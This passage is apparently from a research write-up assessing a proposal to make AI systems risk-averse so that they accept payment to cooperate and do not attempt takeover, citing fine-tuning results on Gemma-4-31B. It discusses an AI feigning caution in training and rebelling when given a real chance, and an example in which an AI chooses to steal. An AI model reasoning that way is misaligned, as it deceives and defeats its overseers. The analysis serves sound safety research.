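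Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open-weight model towards several preset values of β, the measure of risk aversion in their portfolio formula, and report that its choices matched the targets with high precision. Each value of β implies a definite point at which the model should switch from one portfolio to another. For example, one question offers a choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 20%. Under their formula, a chooser should take the second portfolio if β is below 0.0167 and the first if it is above. A model trained to β = 0.01 should therefore choose differently from one trained to 0.02.

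This is the best evidence that training can set a threshold at a chosen point, and it is more precise than anything in the CARA studies. But it comes from a much narrower task, and the portfolio formula cannot serve as a target for long shots, for the reasons given earlier. The same kind of fine-tuning with a CARA target and probabilities from 50% down to one in a million would show whether the precision carries over to long shots.

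### More capable systems

The main objection to the safety proposal is that a far more capable AI might not keep the attitude that training gave it. Every gamble in these experiments was hypothetical, and an AI that understood this could answer cautiously in training and still rebel when it had a real opportunity.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that caution in small gambles may not carry over to a real chance of taking over the world, and point out that every alignment method faces the same problem. They suggest reducing it by offering AIs real payments in training, since capable AIs would probably recognise fake ones. They also think risk aversion is simple enough for a model to learn early, before it understands its situation well enough to pretend. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples. This shows that a model can learn caution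 quickly, but Gemma-4-31B learned it thoroughly and still missed the threshold.

A very powerful AI might also be almost certain that its rebellion would succeed. In that case no payment would work, as the last row of the table of offers shows. Thornley and MacAskill concede this, but reply that weaker AIs will come first, including earlier stages of the same AI's training, and that people could pay those to reveal their real goals and help make their successors safe. The proposal is therefore meant for a limited period, and its value depends on how much useful work people can buy in that time.

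Another worry is that an intelligent AI would reason its way out of these strange preferences. An AI with a = 0.01 would take a sure $4,000 over the winnings from 100 independent coin flips for $100 each, although the flips have about a 97% chance of paying more. Thornley and MacAskill agree that CARA preferences look unwise, but argue that they are stable because they are consistent. A CARA chooser that rejects one flip at a given price also rejects 100 independent flips at 100 times that price, so repetition gives it no reason to change its mind. This argument fully applies only if the AI follows CARA exactly, and they do not expect training to achieve that.

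They reply that a rough approximation would be enough. Even an AI with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller, which is nearly risk-neutral about $1,000, would cooperate for about $3.94 million. There is much less room for error if the coefficient is too large. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With a = 0.01 it cooperates, but with a = 0.1 it steals, because theft has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperation at most 0.51. On all 64 calibration questions, Gemma-4-31B made the choice that an AI with a = 0.1 would make.
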